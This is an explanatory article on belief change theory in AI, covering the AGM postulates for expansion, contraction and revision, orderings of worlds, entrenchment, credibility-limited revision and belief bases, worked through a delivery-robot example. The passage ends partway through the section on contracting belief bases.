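# Knowledge Bases and Belief Change in AI

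## What is a knowledge base, and what does an agent that has one believe?

A knowledge base is a finite store of sentences in a formal language, together with a way of drawing conclusions from them. Engineers use knowledge bases in medical expert systems, robot planners and ontologies (structured catalogues of concepts), where a program has to answer questions whose answers nobody wrote down in advance. Despite the name, some of the stored sentences may be false. Sooner or later, new information conflicts with the store, and the store has to change. Belief change theory, also called belief revision, studies how an agent should add a sentence, give one up, or accept one that contradicts what it already believes.

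The study of belief change grew out of computer science and philosophy at about the same time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). In computer science, Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) described a program that keeps reasons alongside its beliefs. Fagin, Ullman and Vardi (1983), in *On the Semantics of Updates in Databases*, gave the sentences of a database different priorities and looked for the smallest change needed to add a new sentence. John McCarthy, in his *Notes on "On the semantics of updates in databases"* (1983), remarked that this resembled his own work on minimisation, though he doubted that either idea reduced to the other. In philosophy, Isaac Levi posed many of the field's problems in the 1970s, in work such as *Subjunctives, dispositions and chances* (1977), and supplied much of its formal framework. In 1985,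 Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson, who had been studying how legal codes change, published a joint paper with Peter Gärdenfors, who had been studying conditional sentences. The AGM model, named after their initials, is still the core of the theory. A 1980 bibliography, on which Almeida and Casals (2026) build their history in *From Doyle to AGM*, already listed about 250 papers.

### Sentences, worlds and entailment

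Take a delivery robot in an office building. Its language has four basic sentences:

- b: the battery is charged
- c: the parcel is in room 3
- d: the robot can deliver today
- e: the lift works

The robot can build longer sentences from these with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or, allowing both) and → (if … then). The sentence b→d is false only when b is true and d is false. The robot stores the sentences b, b→d and c. It believes neither e nor ¬e.

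In logic, a world is a complete assignment of true or false to every basic sentence. Four basic sentences give sixteen worlds, and each stored sentence rules some of them out. The sentence b excludes the eight in which the battery is flat. Of the eight that remain, b→d excludes the four in which the battery is charged but the robot cannot deliver. The sentence c excludes two more, and the last two worlds differ only in whether the basic sentence about the lift is true.

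A set of sentences A entails a sentence p when p is true in every world where every sentence in A is true. The robot's three sentences therefore entail d, even though nobody stored it, because d is true in both remaining worlds. They also entail c∧d and b∨e. They entail neither e nor ¬e, because the lift works in only one of the two worlds.

Real systems often use richer languages, with names for objects, relations between them, and words like "every" and "some". In their course slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) define truth for such a language relative to an interpretation, which supplies a domain of objects and assigns each relation symbol a relation over that domain. An interpretation plays the same role as a world in the robot example. There are infinitely many interpretations, so a program cannot check each one, as it can with the robot's sixteen worlds, and has to derive conclusions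 by rules of inference.

The textbook section *Questions and Answers*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, explains that querying a knowledge base means asking whether a proposition follows from it. The answer "no" means only that the proposition does not follow, so the proposition may still be true. The robot's system answers no to both e and ¬e, and we can't learn anything about the lift from either answer.

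### What the robot stores and what follows from it

Logicians write Cn(A) for the logical closure of A, the set of all sentences that follow from A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions on Cn. Inclusion, A ⊆ Cn(A), means that every stored sentence is among the consequences of A. Iteration, Cn(A) = Cn(Cn(A)), means that drawing consequences from consequences adds nothing new. Monotony means that if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B), so adding a sentence never removes a conclusion. If the robot finds out that it cannot deliver today and only adds ¬d to its list, it therefore still concludes d. Classical deduction has no way to retract a conclusion, and belief change theory exists to provide one.

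The AGM model also requires compactness, which means that whatever follows from a set of sentences A follows from some finite subset of A. So any unwelcome conclusion follows from a finite set of premises that can be examined, however large the knowledge base is.

We can use Cn to distinguish two meanings of "beliefs". A belief base is a set of sentences, usually finite and not logically closed, that the agent holds in their own right. The robot's belief base is {b, b→d, c}. A belief set, which logicians call a theory, is a set of sentences K that contains all its logical consequences, so K = Cn(K). The robot's belief set is Cn({b, b→d, c}).

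A belief set is infinite if one counts sentences as written, because b implies b∨e, b∨¬e, b∧b and so on without end. Even if one treats logically equivalent sentences as the same, the robot's three sentences have 16,384 different consequences, one for each set of worlds that includes the two in which all three sentences are true. No machine writes out such a set, but the theory uses it because it makes the logic much simpler.

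Whether the robot *believes* all 16,384 depends on what counts as belief. Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) distinguishes an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actively holds to be true, from its implicit beliefs, which follow from them. For example, most adults know enough to determine whether 91 is prime, but most would have to work out that it is 7 times 13. The usual formal model of belief at the time, which went back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, described a believer by the set of worlds the believer considers possible. On that model, everyone believes every consequence of their beliefs. Levesque wanted a logic that also had room for explicit belief, partly because it would be easier to compute with.

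### In what sense an agent believes the consequences

A theory that uses belief sets treats its agent as a perfect reasoner, usually called "logically omniscient". No person or machine is one, but three writers gave different reasons for using closed sets anyway.

In *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984), Levesque proposed characterising a knowledge base by what one can tell it and ask it, leaving aside its internal structures. Two robots, one storing its sentences in a list and the other in a graph, have the same knowledge if they give the same answers after every possible sequence of tellings. The set of sentences closed under logical consequence is a compact way to describe what they share. Levesque also extended the language so that a user can ask about the knowledge base itself. For example, a robot that cannot say whether the lift works can correctly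 answer "no" when asked whether it knows. The approach leaves open what telling should do when the new sentence contradicts the old ones.

Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University connected the closed set to predicting behaviour. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, from electronic devices and circuits up to programs that manipulate symbols, and each level has its own laws. In *The Knowledge Level* (1980), the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Newell argued that there is one more level above these. The knowledge level contains an agent with goals, a set of possible actions and a body of knowledge, but no data structures. Its one law, the principle of rationality, is that if the agent knows an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent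 to compute its behaviour from that law. If the agent holds certain logical sentences, Newell ascribes to it everything that follows from them.

Newell knew that philosophers had rejected this idea many times, since anyone can produce a consequence that a given person has failed to draw. He replied that the knowledge level is an approximation, and often a poor one. It is bad at predicting whether someone remembers a telephone number they have just looked up, or what a student will make of a new set of axioms after a few minutes. But it correctly predicts that people can find the bedroom in their own house, and that somebody who knows arithmetic can add up a column of figures. He admitted that calling a claim an approximation can look like an excuse that would rescue any theory. He thought it was justified here because AI already had a second account, the symbol level, whose models of search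 and memory explain which consequences an agent reaches and how fast. This defence is fair as far as it goes, but it leaves all the hard cases to be explained at the symbol level.

In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, Levi (1999) uses the closed set K to represent what an agent is *committed* to believing, not to make predictions. In his example, Jones fully believes that Bill is Joe's father. When Jones learns that Joe is married to Sue, he becomes committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, whether or not the thought has occurred to him. If he works this out the next day, he comes closer to fulfilling his commitments, but the commitments themselves don't change.

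On Levi's reading, belief change happens only when K itself changes, so inference doesn't count. When the robot computes d from b and b→d, its beliefs stay the same because d was already in K. Levi compares the theory to classical thermodynamics, which relates one equilibrium state to another without describing the path between them. "No one is in perfect doxastic equilibrium," he writes (doxastic means having to do with belief), because limited memory, limited computing capacity and emotion prevent it. Rational agents still have an obligation to improve their performance when they can.

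Newell and Levi therefore disagree about what has gone wrong when an agent misses a consequence. Suppose a customer asks whether the robot can deliver today, and the robot, with b and b→d in its memory, runs out of time and gives no answer. For Newell, the prediction based on the knowledge-level description was wrong, and the robot's search procedure explains why. Levi would say that the description was right and the robot fell short of it. The robot's obligations can be understood as those of its designers. Newell himself regards knowledge as a specification of what a symbol structure should be able to do, and by that specification a missing answer is a fault to repair.

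The commitment reading fits a theory of belief change better. Such a theory describes how an agent ought to change its mind, so examples of people and machines that fail to do so are not evidence against it. Levi accepts that this reading doesn't specify the steps between one state and the next, which a programmer has to find elsewhere. An agent committed to d also doesn't have to end up believing d. If it works out a consequence and finds it unacceptable, it can remove the commitment by giving up one of the premises.

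### A conflict and the ways out of it

Now suppose the dispatcher sends the robot a message that it cannot deliver today. In symbols, the robot learns ¬d. Nothing in the building has changed, so if the message is right, some of the robot's beliefs were wrong all along.

A set of sentences is consistent when all of them are true in at least one world. The robot's old beliefs are all true in only two worlds, and d is true in both, so adding ¬d makes the set inconsistent. Since c and e don't contribute to the inconsistency, checking the four combinations of truth values for b and d is enough to show it.

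| b | d | Stored: b | Stored: b→d | New: ¬d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | true | false | true |
| false | true | false | true | false |
| false | false | false | true | true |

Every row has a "false" somewhere in its last three columns. The robot cannot leave its knowledge base like this, because in classical logic a contradiction implies everything. This follows from the definition of entailment. If there is no world in which all of A is true, then there is no world in which all of A is true and p is false, whatever p is. The robot can also derive any sentence in two steps. For example, from d it may infer d∨e, since an "or" sentence is true whenever one of its sides is. But it also holds ¬d, which rules out d, so e must be true and the lift works. The same steps with ¬e in place of e show that the lift does not work. A knowledge base in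 this state answers yes to every query, so its answers are useless.

The robot can find the conflict by checking a small table, but in general finding conflicts is much harder. A knowledge base with 300 basic sentences has more worlds than there are atoms in the observable universe, and for languages with "every" and "some", no procedure can certify in all cases that a set of sentences is free of contradiction. Newell considered this one of the standing difficulties of logic as a representation. He mentioned that it could be responded to by designing new logics or by treating logic as an approximation of limited scope inside a larger program.

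Logic still has an advantage here over most other ways of storing information. Its rules of inference are explicit, so whether two sentences conflict is a definite question, however long it takes to answer. Newell contrasted logic with pictures and ordinary language sentences, from which people extract knowledge by processes that nobody had managed to write down at the time. But he did not conclude that machines should reason in logic. He once publicly suggested to McCarthy that logic was a tool for analysing knowledge and not the means by which intelligent agents reason, and McCarthy flatly denied it.

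The advantage is limited by which sentences somebody has stored. Almeida and Casals adapt a textbook example in which John was born in Portugal, Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and the two are compatriots. It seems to follow that Massaguassú is in Portugal. Then one learns that it is in Brazil. A human reader notices the contradiction at once, but a program finds it only if its store also contains the facts that compatriots come from the same country and that no town lies in both Portugal and Brazil. Similarly, without b→d, the message ¬d would not have contradicted anything in the robot's memory, and the robot would have kept relying on its battery reading.

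The table also shows how the robot can resolve the conflict, since in three of its rows exactly one sentence is false, and the robot can give up that sentence. If it drops b and keeps b→d, then b→d and ¬d together entail ¬b, so the robot concludes that its battery is flat and heads for the charger. If it drops b→d and keeps b, it believes that its battery is charged but that it cannot deliver, and it has reason to look for another obstacle, perhaps the lift. It can also reject the message and leave its beliefs as they were. Revision in the AGM model always accepts the new sentence, but other models let an agent reject it, which might be wise for a robot with an unreliable dispatcher.

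A more cautious robot could drop both b and b→d, keep c and ¬d, and suspend judgement about the battery. Dropping c would not help, because b and b→d entail d without it.

Entailment does not determine whether the robot should drop b or b→d. Either choice removes one stored sentence and leaves two possible worlds. A person would want to know how often the battery sensor fails, or whether "if charged, can deliver" is a well-tested rule or a rough guess by whoever set the robot up, but the three sentences don't include that information. The AGM model requires an ordering or a selection that encodes preferences between such options before it yields a definite result, and Almeida and Casals complain that it offers designers little guidance on where to get one.

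## What must expansion, contraction and revision do?

The AGM model describes each kind of belief change as a function that takes a belief set K and a sentence p and returns a new belief set. The model does not represent time or record who supplied p. To determine which of these functions a rational agent could use, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed postulates, which are conditions that every rational operation of a given kind should meet.

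### Expansion and contraction

Expansion needs no postulates, because its definition settles every case:

K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

In expansion, the agent adds p, accepts all the consequences and removes nothing. It keeps only the worlds of K in which p is true. The robot's belief set K = Cn({b, b→d, c}) has two worlds, which differ only in whether the lift works. If the robot learns that the lift works (e), K + e has one world. If it expands K by ¬d, no world is left and it believes every sentence. Expansion is therefore safe only when p is compatible with K.

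Contraction, written K÷p, is harder. Suppose the dispatcher says today's deliveries are under review. The robot should stop believing d without starting to believe ¬d. It can't just delete d, because b and b→d would still imply it. So would many other pairs of sentences in K, such as c and c→d, since a closed set contains c→d whenever it contains d. The AGM model has six basic postulates for contraction.

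| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | If p ∉ Cn(∅), then p ∉ K÷p | The agent no longer believes p, unless p is a logical truth. |
| Inclusion | K÷p ⊆ K | The agent acquires no new beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If p ∉ K, then K÷p = K | If the agent didn't believe p anyway, nothing changes. |
| Extensionality | If p↔q ∈ Cn(∅), then K÷p = K÷q | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect. |
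| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | Adding p back restores every old belief. |

Success makes an exception for logical truths because every belief set contains them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an objection to inclusion. People usually stop believing something because they have learned evidence against it, so arguably the contracted belief set should contain that new information, which inclusion forbids.

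Only Recovery limits how much the agent may lose. An agent could satisfy the other five postulates even if it forgot everything except the logical truths whenever it gave up a belief. Recovery is also the most disputed of the six, and the case for or against it depends on how the agent stores its beliefs.

### Choosing among the remainders

To stop believing d, the robot has to admit at least one of the eight worlds in which d is false. Suppose it admits just one, in which the battery is flat, the parcel is in room 3 and the lift works. The robot now believes whatever is true in all three of its worlds, the two old ones and the new one.

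The sentences true in those three worlds form a remainder of K for d, which means a largest subset of K that does not imply d. It cannot be enlarged without implying d, because every sentence of K that it lacks is false in the new world. If the robot puts one of these sentences back, the new world is ruled out, only the two worlds of K are left, and d returns along with the rest of K. Fouillard, Taha and colleagues (2026) checked the theorems of the original AGM paper with the proof assistant Isabelle in *Belief Revision Theory*, which includes the general result that adding any lost belief back to a remainder restores the whole of K.

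Each of the eight worlds yields a different remainder, so the set of remainders, written K⊥d, has eight members. Each remainder keeps 8,192 of the robot's 16,384 different beliefs.

Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied contractions that keep a single remainder, while Gärdenfors had worked on the postulates. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, brought the two lines of work together by letting the agent select several remainders and keep what they have in common. A selection function γ picks at least one remainder whenever there are any, and the contraction is the intersection of those it picks:

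K÷p = ⋂γ(K⊥p)

If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders and K stays as it is. This operation is called partial meet contraction ("meet" is the algebraic term for intersection). In terms of worlds, the robot keeps its original two and adds at least one of the eight in which d is false, which it can do in 255 ways.

At one extreme, full meet contraction uses all the remainders. The robot then has ten worlds, and c is false in four of the new ones. It therefore stops believing that the parcel is in room 3, although nobody questioned where the parcel was. It keeps 64 of its 16,384 beliefs. Fouillard and colleagues prove that full meet contraction always leaves K ∩ Cn(¬p), the old beliefs that also follow from the negation of the sentence given up. For the robot, these are sentences like d→c, "if I can deliver today, the parcel is in room 3", which follows from ¬d.

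Maxichoice contraction, at the other extreme, uses a single remainder. If the robot admits only the world described above, it keeps its belief about the parcel. But it also keeps d∨e and drops d∨¬e, although it had believed both only because it believed d. It is left believing, without evidence, that if it cannot deliver, the lift works. If it then learns that it cannot deliver, it will conclude that the lift works.

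### From contraction to revision

The six basic postulates for revision, written K\*p, run partly parallel to those for contraction.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K\*p = Cn(K\*p) | The result is again a belief set. |
| Success | p ∈ K\*p | The agent believes the new sentence. |
| Inclusion | K\*p ⊆ K+p | The agent believes nothing that expansion would not have given it. |
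| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K\*p = K+p | If p doesn't conflict with K, the agent just adds it. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K\*p | The agent ends up with a contradiction only if p is one. |
| Extensionality | If p↔q ∈ Cn(∅), then K\*p = K\*q | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect. |

When K does not imply ¬p, Inclusion and Vacuity together require that revising K by p give K+p. When K implies ¬p, however, K+p contains every sentence, so Inclusion excludes no outcome, and Vacuity doesn't apply. The other postulates then require only that the agent move to some non-empty set of worlds in which p is true. When the robot learns ¬d, they permit 255 different outcomes.

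Levi proposed building revision out of the other two operations. The Levi identity is:

K\*p = (K÷¬p) + p

The agent first gives up whatever contradicts p, so that it can then add p without contradiction. To revise by ¬d, the robot contracts by d, which brings in some worlds where d is false. It then expands by ¬d, which removes its two original worlds.

The converse, which goes back to the philosopher William Harper, defines contraction from revision. The Harper identity is:

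K÷p = K ∩ (K\*¬p)

Under the Harper identity, an agent gives up p by working out what it would believe if it learned that p was false, and keeping only the current beliefs that would survive. Fouillard and colleagues verified both this construction and the Levi identity. Their proof that the Levi identity yields a proper revision does not use Recovery, so an agent whose contractions violate Recovery can still satisfy the AGM postulates for revision. However, any contraction built with the Harper identity satisfies Recovery.

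The faults of the two extreme contractions become obvious when the Levi identity turns them into revisions. Full meet revision by ¬d leaves the robot with all eight worlds in which d is false, so after one message about today's deliveries it believes only ¬d and its consequences, and has lost everything it knew about its battery and the parcel.

Maxichoice revision leaves the robot with one world, in which every sentence is either true or false. The number of its different beliefs rises from 16,384 to 32,768. The robot is now certain either that the lift works or that it is broken, depending on which world it admitted. After one message that contradicted it, a knowledge base with 300 basic sentences would contain each of those sentences or its negation. A reasonable operation has to lie between these extremes, but the six postulates exclude neither.

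### What the representation theorems prove

A representation theorem shows that the functions satisfying a list of postulates are exactly those one can construct in a particular way. Alchourrón and colleagues proved that a function on K satisfies the six basic contraction postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. The matching theorem for revision follows from the Levi identity.

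Proving one half of the theorem only requires checking that the construction satisfies each postulate. Recovery, for example, holds because a partial meet contraction by d brings in only worlds where d is false, and adding d back removes exactly those worlds.

The other half starts from a function known only to obey the postulates. Almeida and Casals describe AGM operations as "black boxes" because the postulates specify what they do but not how they do it. We can construct a selection function from the original function's outputs by selecting, for each p, every remainder that contains all of K÷p. The theorem shows that the intersection of these remainders is exactly K÷p, so the selection function reproduces the original function's results. This half needs the compactness condition on Cn, which guarantees that any subset of K that does not imply p is contained in a remainder.

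The theorem shows what follows from accepting the six postulates, not that they are correct. Full meet contraction is a partial meet contraction, so anyone who finds it irrational needs further postulates to rule it out. Anyone who favours an operation outside the class has to say which of the six it should be allowed to break. Programmers can guarantee all six postulates by showing that their program intersects selected remainders, whatever rule it uses to select them.

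### Putting the worlds in order

The six basic postulates compare an agent's responses to different messages only when the messages are logically equivalent. A robot can therefore satisfy all six even if it concludes from ¬d that its battery is flat, but from ¬d∧e that the battery is charged and the rule b→d is wrong. It can do this even though e is about the lift, which has no bearing on the battery.

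Two supplementary postulates for revision exclude such behaviour:

- Superexpansion: K\*(p∧q) ⊆ (K\*p)+q
- Subexpansion: if ¬q ∉ K\*p, then (K\*p)+q ⊆ K\*(p∧q)

Together they require that if q is compatible with what the agent believes after learning p, then learning "p and q" has the same result as learning p and then adding q. A robot that infers a flat battery from ¬d must therefore also infer it from ¬d∧e.

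The corresponding postulates for contraction concern giving up a conjunction:

- Conjunctive overlap: (K÷p) ∩ (K÷q) ⊆ K÷(p∧q)
- Conjunctive inclusion: if p ∉ K÷(p∧q), then K÷(p∧q) ⊆ K÷p

Under Conjunctive overlap, if the agent would keep a belief when giving up p and also when giving up q, it must keep that belief when giving up their conjunction. Under Conjunctive inclusion, if the agent loses p in giving up the conjunction, it must also lose everything it would have lost by giving up p alone.

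Hans Rott showed that, given the basic six postulates, a single condition can replace both supplementary revision postulates. Under this condition, K\*(p∨q) equals K\*p, K\*q, or what those two have in common. If somebody tells the robot that its battery is flat or the parcel has moved, it must end up with the beliefs it would have formed from the first report alone, those it would have formed from the second alone, or only the beliefs common to both.

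A second representation theorem shows that a contraction satisfies all eight postulates, including these additions, if and only if its selection function always picks the best remainders according to one transitive relation, which stays the same whichever sentence the agent gives up. Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as C and C is at least as good as D, then B is at least as good as D. In deriving this relation from the postulates, Fouillard and colleagues mark the step that establishes transitivity with the comment "Very difficult proof".

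Each remainder corresponds to one additional world, so ranking the remainders amounts to ranking the worlds. Suppose the robot's engineer trusts the report about the parcel most, the delivery rule b→d less, and the battery sensor least. The sixteen worlds might then fall into four ranks.

| Rank | Situation | Worlds | Of these, d is false in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything is as the robot believes | 2 | 0 |
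| 1 | The battery is flat, but the parcel is in room 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | The battery is charged and the parcel is in room 3, but the robot cannot deliver | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | The parcel is not in room 3 | 8 | 4 |

In 1988, Adam Grove represented such a ranking as a system of concentric spheres around the worlds of K, adapting a picture that the philosopher David Lewis had used for counterfactual conditionals. To revise by p, the agent finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where p is true and takes all the p-worlds in that sphere as its new set of worlds. To contract by p, it finds the nearest worlds where p is false and adds them to the worlds of K. Grove proved that these operations are exactly the orderly partial meet operations.

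When the robot in the table learns ¬d, it comes to believe whatever is true in both of the rank 1 worlds where d is false. It concludes that its battery is flat, and still believes that the parcel is in room 3 and that its delivery rule holds. It remains undecided about the lift, because the two worlds differ only on that point. Full meet revision would have discarded its beliefs about the parcel and the rule, while maxichoice revision would have given it a belief about the lift without grounds.

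An engineer who trusted the sensor more than the rule would swap ranks 1 and 2, and the robot would conclude that its battery is full and the rule is wrong. If the engineer merged the two ranks, the robot would keep c and suspend judgement about the battery.

An ordering alone does not guarantee sensible revision. Full meet revision comes from an ordering that puts every world outside K in the same rank, and maxichoice revision can come from one without any ties outside K, so both can satisfy all eight postulates. The robot behaves sensibly because its engineer ranked a flat battery ahead of a missing parcel and gave the same rank to worlds that differ only about the lift.

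Sometimes an engineer cannot compare two explanations, which is different from considering them equally plausible. Lindström and Rabinowicz generalised Grove's model so that revision is a relation and one message can have several equally reasonable outcomes. In their model, a robot could conclude either that the battery is flat or that the rule is wrong, whereas an AGM robot with tied worlds has to suspend judgement between the two.

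Gärdenfors approached the same choice by ranking sentences. The entrenchment of a belief measures how reluctantly the agent gives it up, and Gärdenfors connected it to the belief's usefulness in inquiry. A law of nature explains more than a single observation does, so it should generally be more entrenched. Write p ≤ q for "p is at most as entrenched as q" and p < q when the reverse does not also hold. Gärdenfors required five things:

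- Transitivity: if p ≤ q and q ≤ r, then p ≤ r.
- Dominance: if p implies q, then p ≤ q, because an agent cannot give up q and still hold p.
- Conjunctiveness: either p ≤ p∧q or q ≤ p∧q, so a conjunction is as entrenched as its weaker part.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly the least entrenched ones.
- Maximality: only logical truths are most entrenched.

When an agent gives up p, and p is not a logical truth, it keeps a belief q exactly when p∨q is more entrenched than p, written p < p∨q. The ranking of worlds explains why the condition uses a disjunction. Let the entrenchment of a sentence be the rank of the nearest world in which it is false. Then p∨q is more entrenched than p if the nearest world where p and q are both false is farther away than the nearest world where p is false. In that case q is true in all the nearest worlds where p is false, so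 the agent can keep q.

For the robot, b and d have entrenchment 1, the rule b→d has 2, and c has 3. When the robot gives up d, it compares d with d∨b. Both have entrenchment 1, so it gives up b too. The sentence d∨c is false only if the robot cannot deliver and the parcel has moved, which first happens at rank 3, so the robot keeps c. It also keeps the rule, because d∨(b→d) is equivalent to b→d, which has entrenchment 2. The spheres give the same results. In general, contraction by entrenchment coincides exactly with orderly partial meet contraction.

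Engineers can therefore supply whichever is easier to get, a judgement about how reliable sentences are or one about how plausible situations are, but they must supply one of them. The basic model determines the robot's new beliefs but not the ordering the robot should use for the next message.

### Must an agent accept everything it is told?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success the most controversial of the basic revision postulates. A robot that satisfies it believes whatever the dispatcher says last, however unreliable the dispatcher is. Ranking the worlds doesn't help, because the ranking only determines which old beliefs the robot gives up to accept the message. If the message is a contradiction, Success requires the robot to believe every sentence.

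David Makinson's screened revision, proposed in 1997, protects a set of core beliefs. The agent ignores any message that contradicts the core beliefs it currently holds. Otherwise it revises, but without removing any of those core beliefs. If the robot has just scanned the parcel in room 3, its engineer might make c a core belief. The robot would then ignore ¬c. It would accept ¬d and keep c, even if its ordinary revision operation would have dropped c.

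Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, worked out a more general version. The agent has a set C of credible sentences and an AGM revision operation \*. Its new operation ∘ works as follows:

- If p ∈ C, then K∘p = K\*p.
- If p ∉ C, then K∘p = K.

Relative success replaces the success postulate. It requires that either p ∈ K∘p or K∘p = K, so the agent either accepts p or keeps its beliefs unchanged.

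If a sentence is in C, the set of credible sentences, its consequences should be too, and if p∨q is in C, at least one of p and q should be. But C should not be closed under the consequences of several sentences taken together, because an agent may find both p and ¬p credible without finding their conjunction credible. For example, the robot could believe a report that the lift works or a report that it doesn't, but not both.

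Hansson and colleagues proved that if C also contains no contradictions and treats equivalent sentences alike, C can be described equally well by a set of core beliefs or by a set of credible worlds. With c as the only core belief, the credible worlds are the eight in which c is true, and the robot considers a message credible if it is true in at least one of them. This test only determines which messages the robot accepts. Ensuring that the robot keeps c after accepting a message requires a further condition, that every world the robot moves to is credible. Makinson instead built this protection into the revision itself.

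Grove's spheres and entrenchment each have a version of this idea. In Grove's picture, the outermost sphere leaves some worlds out, and a message true only in those worlds changes nothing. The robot's engineer could do this by deleting rank 3. With entrenchment, the engineer drops Maximality, so that an ordinary sentence like c can be as entrenched as a logical truth.

Subexpansion, one of the supplementary postulates, becomes implausible if the agent can reject messages. In an example from Hansson and colleagues, p is the claim that there is a living dinosaur in Australia, and q is the claim that Australia has a living tree of a species from the time of the dinosaurs. Suppose the agent has no opinion about q and would reject both p and p∧q. Since it rejects p, K∘p is K, which is compatible with q. Subexpansion then requires the agent to believe q after hearing p∧q. But the agent has rejected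 p∧q and kept its old beliefs, which do not include q. Hansson and colleagues therefore apply Subexpansion only when the agent accepts p.

*Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) shows that no credibility-limited revision, in which an agent may reject new information, exists in a framework that allows the agent's initial beliefs to be inconsistent. Suppose every revision must produce consistent beliefs. An agent that starts with inconsistent beliefs and is told a contradiction can either keep its beliefs or accept the contradiction, and it ends up inconsistent either way.

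*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) derives the rejection of messages from the preference ordering itself, so an engineer doesn't have to specify the credible sentences separately. It uses a kind of ordering called a biorder, under which there may be no best world among those where a message is true. When there is none, the agent keeps its old beliefs, giving up Success to preserve Consistency.

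All of these operations accept or reject a message as a whole. If c is a core belief and the dispatcher sends ¬c∧¬d, the robot ignores the warning about delivery because it came with a claim about the parcel. Selective revision avoids this by applying a function f, which the engineer has to design, to the message p and revising by the result, which gives K\*f(p). For this message, f might return only ¬d.

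The Success objection limits what AGM revision can describe, but most of the theory still applies. In the credibility-limited model, an agent that has decided to believe a message still revises its beliefs in the AGM way. The 1985 postulates describe what happens after that decision, so a robot that receives messages from strangers also needs a way to decide which ones to believe.

### Beliefs that had nothing to do with the message

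The AGM model also allows an agent to lose beliefs unrelated to what it has learned. An agent that replaces K by Cn({p}) whenever p contradicts K, and otherwise just adds p, satisfies the AGM postulates. For the robot, this is full meet revision again, and it forgets where the parcel is when it learns that it cannot deliver today. The supplementary postulates don't prevent this either, because the operation comes from an ordering.

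Parikh, in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, proposed to prevent such losses by dividing the language into subjects. The method sorts the basic sentences, or letters, into groups so that all of K follows from sentences that each use letters from only one group. If the robot believed only b→d and c, then b and d would have to share a group, because no combination of claims about b alone and d alone is equivalent to b→d. The letters c and e would each have their own group. Under Parikh's relevance condition, a message affects only the groups whose letters it uses. A robot with these beliefs that learned b∧¬d would have to give up b→d but keep c.

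This works only if each belief set has a unique finest division. Parikh proved that every finite set of sentences has one, and Kourousias and Makinson, in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, extended the proof to infinite sets. They also showed how to modify AGM operations to always satisfy the relevance condition, which ordinary partial meet revision can violate. The condition is compatible with the AGM postulates, so a designer can add it to them.

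The condition has a surprising effect on the robot's actual belief set, however. The robot believes b and b→d, which together are equivalent to b and d. K is therefore the closure of three separate claims, b, c and d, and its finest division puts each letter in its own group. When the robot learns ¬d, the condition protects c, as intended, but it also protects b, because the battery and the delivery count as different subjects. The robot has to conclude that its battery is charged and its rule b→d is wrong, even if its engineer trusts the rule much more than the sensor.

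K does not record that the robot inferred d from the battery reading, which is the reason the engineer would give for calling the battery relevant. Closing {b, b→d, c} under logical consequence gives the same set as closing {b, d, c}, and in that set the rule b→d is just one of the 256 different consequences of d.

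## Does it matter whether beliefs are stored as a closed theory or as a list?

Two agents can believe the same things and still react differently to the same news. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, p says that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy for the steel industry, and q says that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe's belief base is {p, q}. Bob's is {p, p↔q}, where p↔q means that p and q are either both true or both false. Each base entails everything in the other, so Abe and Bob have the same belief set. When they learn ¬p, both drop p. Abe still believes that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy, but Bob keeps p↔q and concludes that she won't.

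The same thing can happen to the robot, because {b, b→d, c} and {b, d, c} have the same closure. Suppose it learns that its battery is flat. With the first list, it drops b and stops believing that it can deliver, because nothing left on the list supports d, whereas with the second list it still believes d. *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision* (Nebel 1989) uses a base of the same form as the first list: a device is working, and if it is working, its output voltage is 5 volts. An engineer who learns that the device is defective wants to give up the belief about the voltage too, because the reason for it has gone. But a method that keeps as much as possible of the closed set will probably keep that belief, since it doesn't contradict the new information.

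These examples assume that the sentences on a list have a status that their consequences lack, but not everyone who works with belief bases agrees. Wassermann (2010), in *On AGM for Non-Classical Logics*, distinguishes researchers who treat a base as just a compact way of writing down its closure from those who take it to contain what the agent explicitly believes. On the second view, an agent has no reason to keep a derived belief once its support is gone.

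*Belief Bases* (Fermé and Hansson, 2018) illustrates the second view with Susan, who believes that the moon goes round the earth and that her copy of *Don Quijote* is on her bedside table. These beliefs imply that the moon goes round the earth if and only if the book is on the table. When Susan sees that the book isn't there, an AGM agent would have to choose between keeping the belief about the moon and keeping the "if and only if" sentence, because together they imply that the book is on the table. If Susan's beliefs form a base, the "if and only if" sentence disappears with the belief about the book, so she doesn't have to choose.

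### Contracting a list

Partial meet contraction works on a belief base A just as it does on a belief set, except that the remainders are now subsets of the list. The robot's list {b, b→d, c} has two remainders for d, {b, c} and {b→d, c}, whereas the closed set had eight. If the robot selects one remainder, it loses either b or b→d, and if it selects both, it keeps only c. This gives three possible results, compared with 255 for the closed set. All three keep the parcel's location, c, because it belongs to both remainders. Full meet contraction, which made the robot forget the parcel when its beliefs were a closed set, removes more than necessary here but still keeps c.

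Hansson proved that an operation on A is a partial meet contraction if and only if it satisfies four postulates.

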